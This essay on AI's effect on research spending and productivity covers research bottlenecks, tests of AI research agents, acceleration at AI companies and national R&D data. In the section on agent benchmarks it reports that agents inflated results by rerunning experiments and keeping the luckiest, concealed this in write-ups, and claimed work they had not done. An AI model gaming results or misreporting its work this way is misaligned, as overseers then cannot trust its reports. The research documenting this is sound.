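The model's low estimate of the gains from partial automation depends on θ. If θ were −1/2, AI that did half the tasks at 100 times human cost-effectiveness would speed up progress 4.5-fold, and the maximum speedup would be 8-fold instead of 4-fold. If θ were zero, the speedup would be tenfold, with no maximum.

Jones's best evidence is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. The study compared teams made up of different people, though, so it measures how much a weak team member holds back a strong one. A slow experiment may hold back a fast AI system by more or less than that.

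He also points to computer science, where Amdahl's law gives the overall speed of a system as the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, which corresponds to a θ of −1. He argues from history that other tasks must be holding economics back, because a computer does in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced a million times faster. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the speedup may have applied to only a small share of the tasks. If such calculations were 5 percent of the tasks in economics, a millionfold improvement in them would only double progress even at a θ of zero.

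Materials research has the same problem. GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew of before. But as Jones says in his talk, picking a promising material is often the beginning of the research. Someone still has to make it, test it and find a use for it.

Bottlenecks differ greatly between fields. Jones expects a very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work in them is thinking, and to speed up drug development or particle physics much less, because they depend so heavily on experiments. A drug designed in a week would still need years of trials. In mathematics, a computer can check a sufficiently detailed proof, so AI can take on both the search for a proof and much of the checking. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works in a similar way on algorithms. A language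 model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. It has improved on known solutions to several mathematical and computing problems.

Research on AI itself falls between mathematics and drug development. It needs no patients, but testing an idea often means training a model, which takes time and a lot of computing power.

### From wages to purchased computing

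AI research already relied much more on equipment than other research did before AI systems could do any of it. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2024) studied 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated how much computing each model took and how experienced its authors were, then how much computing and experience contributed to performance. Their estimates imply that this kind of research, done by a company, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research generally. Even in chemistry and physics, American universities spend only about 15 percent of their direct research money on equipment.

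Their data end in 2021, when AI systems could not yet run experiments on their own. More recent figures are less complete but point the same way. The Decoder reports that the amount of text OpenAI's models generate per researcher at the company more than doubled with GPT-5.6, its mid-2026 model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a formula for AI research that gives computing for experiments a weight of 0.45 and labour, whether human or AI, a weight of 0.55. Those weights are assumptions, but giving equipment nearly half the weight would be implausible in most sciences.

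This trend is consistent with Jones's result that AI's share of the budget falls as AI improves. Laboratories buy computing both to run AI systems that do a researcher's work and to run the experiments that those systems or human researchers design. Cheaper AI labour makes the experiments the bottleneck, so a laboratory moves money to them. It could spend a shrinking share of its budget on automated research labour and a growing share on computing overall.

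### How far can a project be split up?

In Jones's model, a laboratory that doubles its budget doubles its progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't hold without limit. A factory can make twice as many robots by doubling all its inputs, but a research team that does everything twice only produces a second copy of the same blueprint, which is no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only as far as managers can divide the work into different useful pieces, run them at the same time and combine the results.

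Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives two reasons why AI research cannot be split up endlessly. First, some steps in experiments must wait for earlier ones. If each round of experiments takes a week and its results determine the next round, a company gets 52 rounds a year whether it runs ten AI researchers or ten million. Ten million can try more things in each round, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten the round. Second, researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on which directions to drop.

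AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and notes instantly. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers a project can use. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

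The pace of research after the jump depends on how fast people and machines get better at splitting up the work. If that ability grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it never holds research back. If it grows more slowly, AI still speeds up research, but by less than standard models predict, and perhaps only to a higher steady rate. Trammell notes that almost nobody has measured this. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

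The nearest evidence comes from human scientists who use AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study of papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but studied a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics. Scientists who were already more productive may have adopted AI sooner, so AI probably did not cause the whole threefold difference. The range of topics would be expected to narrow if similar tools lead people to similar questions, but this isn't inevitable. After AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on those whose structures had been unknown.

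### Can AI run a whole project?

AI agents now do very well on research tasks that a computer can score. For example, they have beaten expert researchers at training small language models quickly. Four tests from 2026 gave them less clear-cut tasks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personality traits of language models. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models and access to GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading AI conference.

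They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, reviewing the literature, fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. The agents' judgement was the problem. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half their credit unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them the papers were not good enough, they added caveats instead of changing course. A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

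The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two questions is also a very small sample. But the graders' complaints were specific, and the agents' own reviewing tools had flagged many of the same problems.

Epoch AI's test was narrower and easier to score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

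On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5's notes show that it knew it was doing this, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still could not fully match it, and neither could Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the original paper.

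The human method is a demanding standard because it worked well enough to publish. Many human teams with the same computing budget would probably also have failed to invent something as good. The misleading write-ups may matter more for costs. If a person has to check everything an agent reports, cheaper AI does not remove that human work.

A larger benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), found the same problem. It gave nine agents open problems from 15 papers, and most of the 135 submissions failed its integrity checks. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved or came close to solving 4 of the 15 problems. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating in their agents' logs, so dishonest reporting seems to depend on the task and the model.

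Scores are higher on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two averaged 65 percent. Jones points out that an average score is a poor guide when a project is sensitive to mistakes, because one bad step can spoil the good ones, so this score doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of Epoch's job. He would count the tasks that AI does both reliably and more cheaply than a person. When he applied this to PaperBench, a 2025 test that breaks the replication of 20 AI papers into 8,316 small tasks, the best model could do 21 percent. With θ at −1, perfect AI on that share of tasks would speed up replication by only 60 percent.

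None of these tests measures what a mixed team can achieve. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives each task to whoever does it best, so people would still handle judgement and checking while agents did the engineering. An agent that fails every time it works alone could still greatly speed up a human researcher.

### How much faster are researchers with AI?

Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary widely. In an Anthropic report cited by wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, heavy users reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The commenter is sceptical because an earlier study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to its software as in 2024, but said that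 this measure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

To measure progress at Anthropic directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

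Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The results also come mainly from tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks AI does best.

Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use it better. If computing power grows at its usual pace, methods must improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power to test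 their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, and computing for experiments stays the same, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

This calculation assumes fairly weak bottlenecks, because its formula is equivalent to setting θ to zero. If θ were −1, with labour and computing equally important and computing fixed, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace at which methods improve. If methods are improving two to three times as fast, either AI research has weaker bottlenecks than Jones's typical field, or Anthropic also bought more computing for experiments.

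Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company sped up partly because its researchers had more computing for experiments. A company whose researchers start working faster has a strong reason to give them more computing to test their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of research takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing for experiments stays the same, but only twice as much if computing doubles too. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half instead of at 80 percent. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train Anthropic's models as the explanation, but training is separate from experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a company with the same AI systems and no extra chips would have sped up much less.

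## Would cheaper research raise the share of income spent on it?

AI has made some research tasks cheaper and will probably do the same for others. If the price of research halves, companies will spend more on it only if they buy more than twice as much.

### One company with cheaper research

Suppose a software company's annual revenue is $20 million times the square root of the number of research projects it runs that year. A hundred projects bring in $200 million, and four hundred bring in $400 million. If each project costs $1 million, the company runs 100 and spends $100 million, because one more would bring in slightly less than it costs.

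If AI halves the cost of a project to $500,000, the company keeps funding projects until the next one would bring in less than that, which happens at 400 projects. Its spending doubles to $200 million.

The square root is one case of a general rule. Let the payoff be proportional to R^k, where R is research effort and k is a number between 0 and 1. The lower k is, the faster the returns to extra research shrink. The company expands until the last unit of research earns exactly its price p:

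k × payoff ÷ R = p, so spending = p × R = k × payoff

Solving for R shows how spending depends on the price:

spending is proportional to (1 ÷ p)^(k ÷ (1 − k))

Halving the price of research doubles spending when k is 0.5 (an exponent of 1), raises it by only 19 percent when k is 0.2 (an exponent of 0.25), and multiplies it by eight when k is 0.75 (an exponent of 3). The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on k, which is hard to measure. The earlier figure of 0.75, for how progress responds to extra researchers, is probably too high for a company's payoff, since customers will usually pay less for the tenth improvement to a product than for the first.

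The company always spends the same fraction, k, of its payoff on research. With AI, the software company's research budget has doubled, but so has its income from research, so it still spends half. For a whole economy, this suggests that the share of income spent on research will rise only if income from ideas grows faster than other income.

### Why a whole economy responds less

The software company's calculation assumes that its rivals do nothing new. Lucking and colleagues found that most of a company's return on research comes from taking sales from rivals. If every company gets the same AI, each loses part of its gain to the others.

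The research-share formula takes account of this, because new ideas compete for the same profits as old ones:

research share = b × g ÷ (r − y + g)

Here b is the fraction of GDP that ideas earn as profits, g and y are the growth rates of ideas and of GDP, and r is the interest rate. In the earlier example, where b was 10 percent, research took 3.3 percent of income. Suppose automated research raises idea growth from 2 to 20 percent and nothing else changes:

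research share = 0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.04 + 0.20) = 8.3 percent

Ideas arrive ten times as fast, but the share of the country's income spent on research is only two and a half times as large. That share is still below the 10 percent ceiling set by profits.

The made-up economy with a GDP of $1,000 billion and 10,000 ideas shows why. Each idea was worth about $167 million when the number of ideas grew by 2 percent a year. If the number grows by 20 percent a year, new ideas erode the profits from each existing one so quickly that an idea is worth only about $42 million. Inventors find 2,000 new ideas in the year, worth about $83 billion in total, and spend that much finding them. Since they can't spend more on an idea than it is worth, ideas can arrive this fast only if the cost of finding one has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

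That cost also has to keep falling. If GDP grows by 3 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 20 percent, the profit on each idea shrinks by about 14 percent a year, so the cost of finding new ones must fall as fast. If AI cut the cost to a quarter and then stopped improving, new ideas would soon stop being profitable, idea growth would slow, and the research share would fall back. The same would happen after a one-time cut of any size, so in this model a lasting rise in the research share depends on how quickly research keeps getting cheaper.

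Machines could raise idea growth permanently, though, because their number grows with the economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of this in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In the growth model they use, from Charles Jones, long-run idea growth equals population growth times the ratio of how much extra researchers help to how quickly ideas get harder to find. That ratio is about 1/3, based on data from Bloom and colleagues. If machines do the research, it rises to 1/2, because more ideas make the economy larger and a larger economy builds more machines.

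Ideas would then grow one and a half times as fast, at 3 percent instead of 2, which raises the research share in the formula from 3.3 to 4.3 percent. Trammell and Korinek also cite a higher estimate of the ratio, 3/5, which allows for the average researcher having become less able as the profession has grown. Companies could avoid that problem by running copies of their best AI system. On this estimate, ideas grow two and a half times as fast, at 5 percent, and research takes 5.6 percent of income. If the ratio is 1 or more, as it may be for computer chips and software, research feeds back on itself so strongly that growth has no steady rate, and the formula no longer applies.

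### Interest rates, copying and profits

Faster growth would change the other numbers in the formula too. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard rule, which Trammell and Korinek use, is:

interest rate = impatience + η × growth rate of consumption

The number η (eta) measures how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. If η is 1, interest rates rise point for point with growth, so the gap between them stays the same and research's share of income doesn't change. If η is 2, the gap widens by one point for every point of extra growth. Raising growth from 3 to 10 percent would then widen the gap from 4 points to 11 and reduce research from 8.3 to 6.5 percent of income.

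In models of creative destruction, an inventor earns profits only until somebody invents something better. Trammell and Korinek point out that if inventions kept arriving faster, each inventor's period of profit would shrink towards zero and nobody would pay for research. Too little profit limits research in these models, so giving laboratories more machines doesn't help. They describe one case, from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which AI speeds up one of the two stages of research and growth falls, because an inventor who completes the other stage earns profits for a shorter time.

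Total research spending can stay close to the ceiling when the next inventor takes over an inventor's profits, because the money still goes to somebody who paid for research. Imitators who take those profits have paid for none. A rough way to include imitation is to add the yearly chance that a copy wipes out an idea's profit to the formula's denominator. With a chance of 20 percent a year, or about five years of protection on average, idea growth of 20 percent supports a research share of only 4.5 percent.

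AI could also raise the ceiling. Comin's estimate that ideas earn 5.6 percent of GDP assumes that new capital goods account for a third of GDP. If machines took over so much work that capital goods accounted for two-thirds, ideas would earn 11 percent at the same prices. Trammell and Korinek expect income to shift from workers to owners of capital if AI automates most production. But the owners might have no pricing power, and then their extra income would pay for machines rather than reward invention.

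| Case | b | g | r − y | Yearly chance of copying | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0 | 3.3% |
| Ideas grow ten times as fast | 10% | 20% | 4% | 0 | 8.3% |
| The same, with higher interest rates | 10% | 20% | 11% | 0 | 6.5% |
| The same as the second row, with copying | 10% | 20% | 4% | 20% | 4.5% |
| The same as the second row, with double the profits | 20% | 20% | 4% | 0 | 16.7% |
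| GDP grows faster but ideas do not | 10% | 2% | 11% | 0 | 1.5% |

In the last row, AI speeds up ordinary production but not research. Interest rates rise, ideas lose value, and the share of income spent on research falls to less than half its old level while the economy grows quickly.

### When cheaper research takes less money

Unlike the software company, many companies can't always use more research results, because a new design earns nothing until a factory makes it and a sales team sells it. Suppose a maker of car parts has the factories and staff to launch about ten new products a year, and its payoff in millions of dollars is 90 × R ÷ (R + 10), where R is the number of research projects. The payoff stays below $90 million however many projects the company runs. Like the software company, it stops adding projects when the next one would bring in less than it costs.

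| Cost per project | Projects | Research spending | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 5 | $20 million | $30 million |
| $2.25 million | 10 | $22.5 million | $45 million |
| $1 million | 20 | $20 million | $60 million |
| $250,000 | 50 | $12.5 million | $75 million |

As research gets cheaper, the company at first spends more on it, because it has factories that need designs. Once it has plenty of designs, further cost cuts mostly save it money. When the cost falls from $1 million to $250,000, the company does two and a half times as much research for less than two-thirds of the money. If Fort and colleagues are right that inventions have not become harder to produce but growth has become harder to get from them, many companies may be in this position.

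A bottleneck inside the research itself would instead limit how far spending rises. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory where AI does half the tasks for free gets at most four times as much progress from the same budget, as if the price of research had fallen to a quarter. The software company would therefore raise its budget to at most four times its original size. Nearly all the extra money would go to people and experiments, and part of it would probably end up as higher pay.

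### Would AI be put to work on research at all?

The argument so far assumes that only research becomes cheaper. But an hour of computing that runs a research agent could also run one that processes insurance claims, and the computer's owner will sell that hour to whoever pays more. If AI makes everything else cheaper at the same pace, the relative price of research won't change.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a version of this argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think AI will bring larger gains by automating ordinary work than by advancing science, whereas Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have all described science as the main way, or one of the main ways, AI will benefit people. Erdil and Barnett start from what research has contributed in the past.

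American output per hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Of this, 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 points to research that companies paid for. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 for publicly funded research, using Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates. All research therefore accounts for about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Additional equipment accounts for about half.

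Erdil and Barnett then compare these contributions to growth with what Americans spend. Companies' research contributes a tenth of the growth and extra equipment contributes half, a ratio of one to five. Americans spend about $1 trillion a year on private research and $5 trillion on equipment, buildings and other capital, which is the same ratio. They spend even more on labour, and about twenty times as much on workers in general as on workers who do research. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn more by automating the work on which the economy spends most than by automating research. Companies also keep little of the value their research creates, which gives them even less reason to use AI for it.

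The one-fifth figure probably understates what research does. People buy more machines when machines improve, so some of the growth that statisticians credit to equipment would not have happened without research. By a common rule of thumb, when capital earns a third of national income, each point of growth from technology eventually brings another half point through investment. That raises research's contribution from 0.4 to 0.6 points, or nearly a third of growth. Even 0.4 points implies benefits of about $3 for every dollar spent, using Jones and Summers's formula with a discount rate of 5 percent and a research share of 2.7 percent. The people who pay for research keep only part of that $3, so the return supports Erdil and Barnett's claim about incentives more than their claim that research matters less than people think.

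Growth forecasts can also account for the incentive problem. With its default settings, GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and growth, predicted that the economy would grow 23 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls that far too aggressive and lists optional corrections. One, the "R&D wedge", lowers investment in the model because developers capture only part of the value of their research.

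Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. They reason that by the time AI can do the rest, it will already have taken over many simpler jobs.

Critics reply that research on AI may be an exception. Its researchers are among the best-paid workers anywhere, so replacing them would save money even while AI agents were expensive to run. Few rules require a human to do the work. A system that is sometimes excellent and often wrong can still be useful in research, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable. AI companies also understand their own research better than they understand insurance or retail. Governments competing for military power might automate research on chips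 and weapons first, even if other uses added more to GDP.

Later evidence has favoured the critics on timing. Erdil and Barnett, who used OpenAI's early-2025 model GPT-4.5 to sort research tasks, could point out that automated coding had not greatly sped up research. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast in 2026 suggests that automated coding has now sped up research in at least one field. But AI research is a small part of all research, and the critics' points about pay, regulation and expertise mostly don't apply to chemistry or car design. Erdil and Barnett may still be closer to the truth about the national research share.

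### Can growth pay for more research?

The profit formula takes growth as given. But a larger economy can afford more research, which makes it larger still. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when this feedback makes growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

The model has two loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips make research more productive in every field, including software and chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computing, which does more research and more ordinary work. Ideas also get harder to find, which slows growth. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than this drag.

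The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that AI would need to take over only 13 percent of tasks, spread evenly across all sectors including research, for growth to explode. Taking over 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly. In an illustrative calculation, automating all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years.

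These thresholds are low because the calculation leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes that AI's tasks and people's tasks combine as they do in Benjamin Jones's model when θ is zero, so that enough extra work on some tasks can always make up for the others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks matter. With bottlenecks, extra AI workers would add less and less, and growth would trail off unless AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. Jones's evidence that θ is about −1 in the typical field is a good reason to doubt the 13 percent figure, but a weaker reason to doubt the loops themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. It is not an independent check, because it draws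 on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden.

The economic loop also needs somebody to reinvest the extra output in research. A country could do that with a constant research share, since 3 percent of a much larger income buys much more research. In the profit model, whether anyone would want to reinvest depends on how much of the research's value they keep.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

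In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress at AI companies could keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They multiply three elasticities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

One elasticity is the response of algorithms to research effort. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled every year. Research effort has also roughly tripled, so this elasticity is about 1. Another is the response of AI's capability to more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third is the response of research effort to more capable AI, and they found almost no direct evidence on it. So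 they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × required response = 1, so required response = 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15

For the loop to sustain itself, each new point on the index must make research about 15 percent more productive, because gaining a point takes roughly 15 percent more research effort. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early studies found no clear benefit to engineers from AI tools, while Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 percent, which is below the threshold.

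The 9 percent estimate could easily be too high or too low. Staff probably overestimate their own gains, and if Claude really made them twice as productive, each point was worth only about 4 percent. But the average covers a period in which AI tools became useful quite suddenly. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19 percent, and the loop has already passed the threshold. The threshold may also have risen. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew twice as fast without any faster progress in algorithms, the threshold would double to about 31 percent. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns are rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

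Below the threshold, AI companies can speed up progress only by buying more computing or hiring more people, which requires bigger budgets. Above it, progress could accelerate on a fixed budget, so the share of income spent on research might stay flat even as the amount of research increased enormously. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect that such high returns would attract still more investment.

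Their calculation leaves out the economic loop, which they treat as slower. The loop already works within individual companies, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, though much of the money so far has come from investors who expect revenue later. Across the whole economy, the loop is weak. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

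Cunningham and colleagues also mention that AI companies could "run out of GDP". If AI research takes 0.5 percent of GDP and its budget triples every year while GDP grows by 5 percent, the budget would exceed the whole of GDP in about five years. The budget's growth would have to slow well before then unless AI made the economy grow far faster. A country's research share could therefore rise quickly for a few years and then stop rising for lack of income, even if good projects remained.

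### What each view implies for the ratio

Most of these works are about growth, so their implications for research intensity have to be worked out.

| View | What happens to research | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Profit model, research costs fall once | More research for some years | Rises, then falls back |
| Profit model, research costs keep falling | Ideas keep arriving faster | Rises towards the profit ceiling |
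| Erdil and Barnett | AI goes mainly into ordinary work | Flat or falling |
| Davidson and colleagues | Research and output speed up together | Can stay constant |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI progress still depends on bigger budgets | Rises until budgets run into GDP |

A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would also raise spending by much less than growth. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, calculate the best share of output to invest in AI, which is not the same as research spending. With weak climate policy, the best share in 2100 is 3.3 percent if AI has a modest effect on growth and 5.1 percent if AI roughly doubles growth.

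How much GDP will grow is disputed. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Even half a point in each of four years would make GDP only 2 percent larger, which on its own would lower a research share of 3.4 percent by less than a tenth of a point. Nearly all of any change in the share would then come from changes in research budgets.

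If GDP did surge, research spending would grow exceptionally fast even at a constant share of income. At 20 percent growth a year, a country that kept its research share at 3 percent would double its research spending in less than four years. Comparing only the share with past levels would miss this growth.

Trammell argues that in an economy with self-replicating robots, living standards could also explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse. Real growth figures weight each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes abundant and nearly free soon adds very little to measured growth. The research ratio avoids part of this problem because it divides dollars by dollars and needs no price index. It would still show how much of their income people chose to spend on research, but it would be a poor guide to how much they discovered.

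## Is AI already pushing research spending up?

AI is already pushing up research budgets in the industries that build it. The national figures that would show whether it is also raising research intensity are published a year or two late, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from company accounts.

### A boom in two industries

The OECD tracks the published accounts of 60 of the world's largest corporate research spenders. After inflation, their research spending grew 5.6 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 13.9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the OECD's November 2026 release, which Gibson reports. The 2025 industry figures below come from the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data*, a guide to the tracker.

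| Industry | Growth in 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer services | about 15% | 23% |
| IT hardware and electronics | about 7% | 20% |
| Life sciences | about 0% | 2% |
| Cars and aerospace | falling | falling |
| All 60 companies | 5.6% | 13.9% |

Software companies accounted for 35 percent of the group's research spending in 2025 and hardware companies for at least another 25 percent. Based on those shares, the two industries contributed about 13 of the 13.9 percentage points of growth in early 2026. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, raised its research spending by 43 percent in 2025, before adjusting for inflation, and Meta raised its by more than 30 percent.

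Government research budgets shrank over the same period. Across the OECD they fell by 3.7 percent after inflation in 2024 and by 2.7 percent in 2025, which left them below their 2020 level. The American budget fell by 7.8 percent, Japan's by 3.7 percent and Germany's by 0.9 percent. Federally funded research is about 0.63 percent of American GDP, so a 7.8 percent cut, once it reaches laboratories, would lower total American research spending by about 0.05 percent of GDP.

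The acceleration is much harder to see worldwide. Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) reports an estimate by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization that research spending grew by a little over 3.3 percent after inflation in 2025 and will reach $3.4 trillion in 2026. Corporate research spending grew by 5.8 percent to $1.5 trillion. The world economy usually grows by about 3 percent a year, so the share of world output spent on research probably hardly changed in 2025.

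China's research spending grew 8.2 percent in 2025, slower than its average of 10 percent a year since 2021, according to *China now spends 2.8% of its economy on research* (2026). In Germany, companies' research spending stagnated and their research staff shrank, according to Stifterverband's *Ausgaben für Forschung und Entwicklung der Wirtschaft stagnieren* (2026).

### What the company figures imply for the national share

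The 60 companies account for about 46 percent of the research done by the world's 2,000 largest corporate spenders. Since 2018, growth in their research spending has usually been within one or two percentage points of the official figure for business research in the OECD.

Suppose the first half's 13.9 percent growth held for all of 2026 and applied to every company. Businesses do about 73 percent of the OECD's research, so if other research stayed flat, total research spending would grow by 10 percent. With GDP growing by 2 percent, research intensity would rise from 2.7 to about 2.9 percent. If companies outside the group did not raise their spending, business research would grow by about 6.4 percent and research intensity would reach 2.77 percent.

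The lower figure is probably closer, because the growth is concentrated in a few companies. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) found that all the growth in research and capital spending among listed American companies came from the largest firms that were positive about AI. In the US national accounts, research spending grew by only 1.4 percent after inflation in 2025, even though many of the fastest-growing spenders are American. But the tracker missed the first wave of AI research, because start-ups did most of it.

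### Which data-centre spending counts as research?

Much of the money in the AI boom goes to buildings and chips. Computing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of American business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947, according to the San Francisco Fed (2026). Most of this investment is not research spending, even when the buildings later house research.

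Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion and rents it to an AI developer for $2.5 billion a year. The developer uses 60 percent of the computing power for experiments and 40 percent to answer customers' questions. The $10 billion is investment in buildings and equipment. The rent includes $1.5 billion a year of research spending and $1 billion a year for running a service. Adding the $10 billion to the research total would count the same chips twice, since the rent already pays for them.

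The headline US research total includes rented computing but not the chips a company buys, so two companies doing identical experiments can report quite different research spending in the same year.

Data-centre construction can lower research spending as a share of GDP, because it adds to GDP without adding to research. The St. Louis Fed reports that AI-related investment added more to American growth in 2025 than information technology did during the dot-com boom. Imported chips don't add to GDP, so the effect is smaller than the amount invested suggests.

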